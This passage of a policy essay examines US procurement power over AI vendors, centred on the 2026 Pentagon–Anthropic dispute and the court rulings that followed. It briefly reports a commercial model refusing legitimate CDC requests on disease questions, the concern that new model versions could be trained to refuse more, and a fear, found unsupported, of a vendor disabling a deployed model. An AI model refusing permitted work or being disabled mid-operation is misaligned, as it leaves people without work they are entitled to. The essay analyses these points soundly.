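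Of the four appeals courts that considered the mandate, only the Ninth Circuit sided with the government, and it later vacated its decision as moot. The mandate expired in May 2023 without ever being enforced, so the Supreme Court was unlikely to settle the disagreement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Vax Mandate Orders Muddy President’s Procurement Act Authority* (2023).

Courts also disagreed about Biden's order that contractors pay at least $15 an hour. The Tenth Circuit upheld it over a dissent. The Fifth Circuit called it a valid use of the Act in February 2025 but told the trial court to consider the major questions doctrine, according to Law360's *5th Circuit* (2025). The Ninth Circuit had ruled the other way in *State of Nebraska v. Julie A. Su*, holding that the Act's statement of purpose doesn't by itself authorize a wage rule. That ruling matters for AI because the Ninth Circuit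 covers California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are headquartered.

An accuracy test for a benefits agency's assistant would have an obvious link to efficient purchasing, since wrong payments cost money. A requirement to protect model weights would have a slightly less direct link, but a thief who copied the weights could study the agency's assistant for weaknesses. A duty to test products that the vendor sells only to private customers would look more like the vaccine mandate. The government would have to argue that safer AI elsewhere eventually makes its own contracts cheaper or better.

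The more openly an administration says it is using purchasing to change the whole industry, the easier its rule is to challenge. The rule is safer in court if the government can justify it for its own purchases and the effect on the rest of the industry is a by-product.

The Regulatory Review's *A Fresh Look at the President's Procurement Power* expects most ordinary contractor rules to survive, because the vaccine mandate required millions of people to get a medical treatment, while a typical order governs only how contractors behave. AI testing is closer to the typical order. Congress could remove most of the doubt by authorizing the tests in a statute, as it did for FedRAMP's security reviews.

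### Commercial terms and the use of deviations

A 1994 law tells agencies to prefer commercial products when those products meet their needs. The purchasing regulation generally limits contracts for such products to clauses that a law or executive order requires, or that fit normal commercial practice. The preference gives agencies access to products that companies have already developed for other customers and spares vendors a special set of government terms.

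Most AI assistants are commercial products, so unusual testing or disclosure terms conflict with the government's preference for buying on standard commercial terms. Burr & Forman called GSA's March draft of its AI clause a significant departure from the government's standard commercial buying practices. Under the draft, for example, the government would own any model that a vendor fine-tuned for it under the contract. Private buyers could weaken the objection that such terms are not commercial by adopting similar ones, which would then be normal commercial practice.

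GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its purchasing regulation. A deviation can skip most of the steps a formal rule usually requires before it takes effect, such as publication, a comment period and a response to the comments. The government had used a similar shortcut for the vaccine mandate, leaving formal regulations for later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Order 14042 Requirements for COVID-19 Vaccination of Federal Contractors*.

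GSA's clause became mandatory about seven months after its first draft. The Pentagon took about five years to get from the first version of CMMC to a finished contract rule, though it also redesigned the scheme in that time. Speed is useful when the tests may be out of date within a year, but a deviation can't override a statute.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon used its purchasing power to demand fewer restrictions from an AI company, which refused. The fullest public account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

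Anthropic had already passed the government's security reviews. The Pentagon gave it a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in June 2025 its Claude models received FedRAMP High authorization. Throughout this time, Anthropic's terms prohibited the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language. At a meeting on February 24, he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without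 the restrictions.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On March 3 he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under a 2010 law and a 2018 law. Yet on March 4 Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with the company, emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

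#### What each side argued

The Pentagon said that it, not a private company, must decide which tasks are safe for its AI tools. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter a model in the middle of an operation. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad, and Michael said this raised doubts about whether the company would make its software stop working. He also said that Anthropic had wanted the military to call for permission in real time if it needed an exception to the two prohibitions.

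Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. It said the executive's question reflected a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use the executive had asked about. Anthropic also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Its lawyer told the appeals court that the government could simply decline to buy a model that didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

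The Pentagon has a strong claim to decide how the military uses lawful tools, and needing a supplier to approve exceptions during a battle is a real problem. The fear of a remote shutdown has much less support. Anthropic presented undisputed evidence that it can't see the Pentagon's prompts or change a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and in the California case the government retreated from its claim of a back door.

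The Pentagon's better argument is that it will want newer models, which Anthropic could train to refuse more. However, the Pentagon and its cloud providers already test each new Claude model before using it, and the government did not explain in its record why those tests would miss such a change. Testing every version for unwanted refusals would address much of the worry, although no test could rule out behaviour that appears only in rare conditions.

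#### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic sued in California over the 2010 law and in the federal appeals court in Washington over the 2018 law. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair hearing. She also held that the company did not fall under the 2010 law, which concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Her ruling blocked the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic. She accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another AI supplier.

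On September 25 the Washington court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority held that this requires no bad motive. The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term rather than for its views, and accepted that the military could make a "clean break" instead of studying each contractor's use of Claude. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, saying that Congress did not mean the law to cover a contractor openly enforcing limits the government dislikes.

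On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are too few to support a confident forecast. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, while civilian agencies may use it. An appeal in the California case was also pending in October, so this could change too.

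### Can a strong buyer get safeguards removed?

The dispute supports this claim for limits on use. Anthropic gave up most of its contractual restrictions, and by January 2026 its terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Anthropic's government models, Claude Gov, also have weaker monitoring than its commercial ones. The monitoring system records a risk score for each prompt, but it can't block anything and Anthropic can't see the scores. Court records don't show how much of this came from pressure and how much from ordinary work for a customer with unusual needs.

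Some loosening was reasonable. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which has good reasons to ask about dangerous diseases. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised the same concerns. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. In a leaked memo, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in that deal as "safety theater", but he runs Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, so the memo is weak evidence that OpenAI conceded anything.

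The Pentagon pressured Anthropic over how the military could use its model. It didn't ask the company to test less, publish less or weaken the commercial product. The looser terms applied only to the government edition, and a stricter filter might be limited to that edition too. A purchasing rule can therefore lower safeguards for the government's own use without lowering them for everyone else.

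Anthropic's main Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, but the company said the full set of government measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns. The government gained most of its leverage by threatening Anthropic's sales to other companies. Judge Lin found the ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic illegal, along with the other measures she reviewed.

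The remaining designation could still make other suppliers cautious. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, says in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling makes the 2018 law a potentially coercive purchasing tool.

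This is a problem for assurance, because an accurate approval has to state where a product should not be used. A developer may be reluctant to write "not reliable enough for this task" if a buyer could treat the warning as defiance. The government's reviewers could solve this by testing the product and setting those limits in the approval themselves. The military would keep its authority over use, and the developer could report a weakness without having to enforce a ban.

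### What survives a change of administration?

The next president can cancel an executive order, and agency heads can usually withdraw memoranda and deviations. President Trump revoked Biden's $15 wage order in March 2025, weeks after the Fifth Circuit upheld it. The software attestation rule was also revoked, in January 2026.

But some memoranda last. FedRAMP ran on one for eleven years, under three presidents, before Congress put it into law. It probably survived because vendors had already paid for their approvals and agencies were using the approved products. The attestation rule had much less time to build such support. A memorandum may therefore be a useful first step towards a statute if agencies and vendors come to rely on it.

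The order against Anthropic also shows how quickly politics can override an approval. Agencies began cutting off access to Claude the same day, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected a request to authorize a Claude model the next day. No new security test prompted either action. If approvals can be withdrawn for reasons unrelated to a product's safety, a bank or hospital has less reason to rely on them.

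Statutes are harder to cancel, but they also become outdated. Congress wrote the 2010 law with attacks through global supply chains in mind, and in 2026 judges had to decide how it and the 2018 law applied to an American company's terms of use for an AI model. A statute that listed particular AI tests could become outdated much sooner.

Congress could instead require outside testing by law and let a technical agency update the tests. Section 1513 of the 2026 defence act takes roughly this approach to AI security. But the Pentagon appears not to have published the framework Congress required, so a statute still depends on officials willing to carry it out.

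### Powers that don't depend on a sale

A developer can avoid a purchasing condition by giving up government customers. Two other approaches, one in use and one proposed, would be harder to avoid.

| | Procurement authorization | June 2026 order on pre-release access | Amodei's proposed law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those that want government sales | Those with top models that agree to take part | Leading developers, whether or not they sell to the government |
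| Timing | Before an agency uses a product | Up to 30 days before release | During development as well as before release |
| Models kept for internal use | Only if the developer accepts a company-wide review | Not covered unless the developer plans to release them | Covered |
| How it could end | Withdrawal of the rule, or repeal if it is in a statute | A new executive order | Repeal by Congress |

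The June order calls for a voluntary framework and disclaims any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), calls the result a licensing system in practice.

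These powers can protect private customers directly, because they affect whether a model reaches the market. The Pentagon had already excluded Anthropic by June, so it had no purchase left to withhold, but the Commerce Department could still stop a release. The drawback is secrecy. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information. If the government published an authorization standard, other buyers and developers would know much more about what it had checked.

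Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes going further by requiring leading developers to assess their risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The waiting period would apply to a model that may never be sold. A purchasing office could ask about such a model as a condition of buying another product, but a developer that found the condition too burdensome could give up the sale and continue without complying.

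The proposal would also bind Amodei's own company, but he is still not a neutral adviser, because large developers can often afford to comply with rules that smaller rivals cannot. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the proposal "regulatory capture". Congress would have to pass the proposal, but an administration can start asking for better evidence in its next AI contract.
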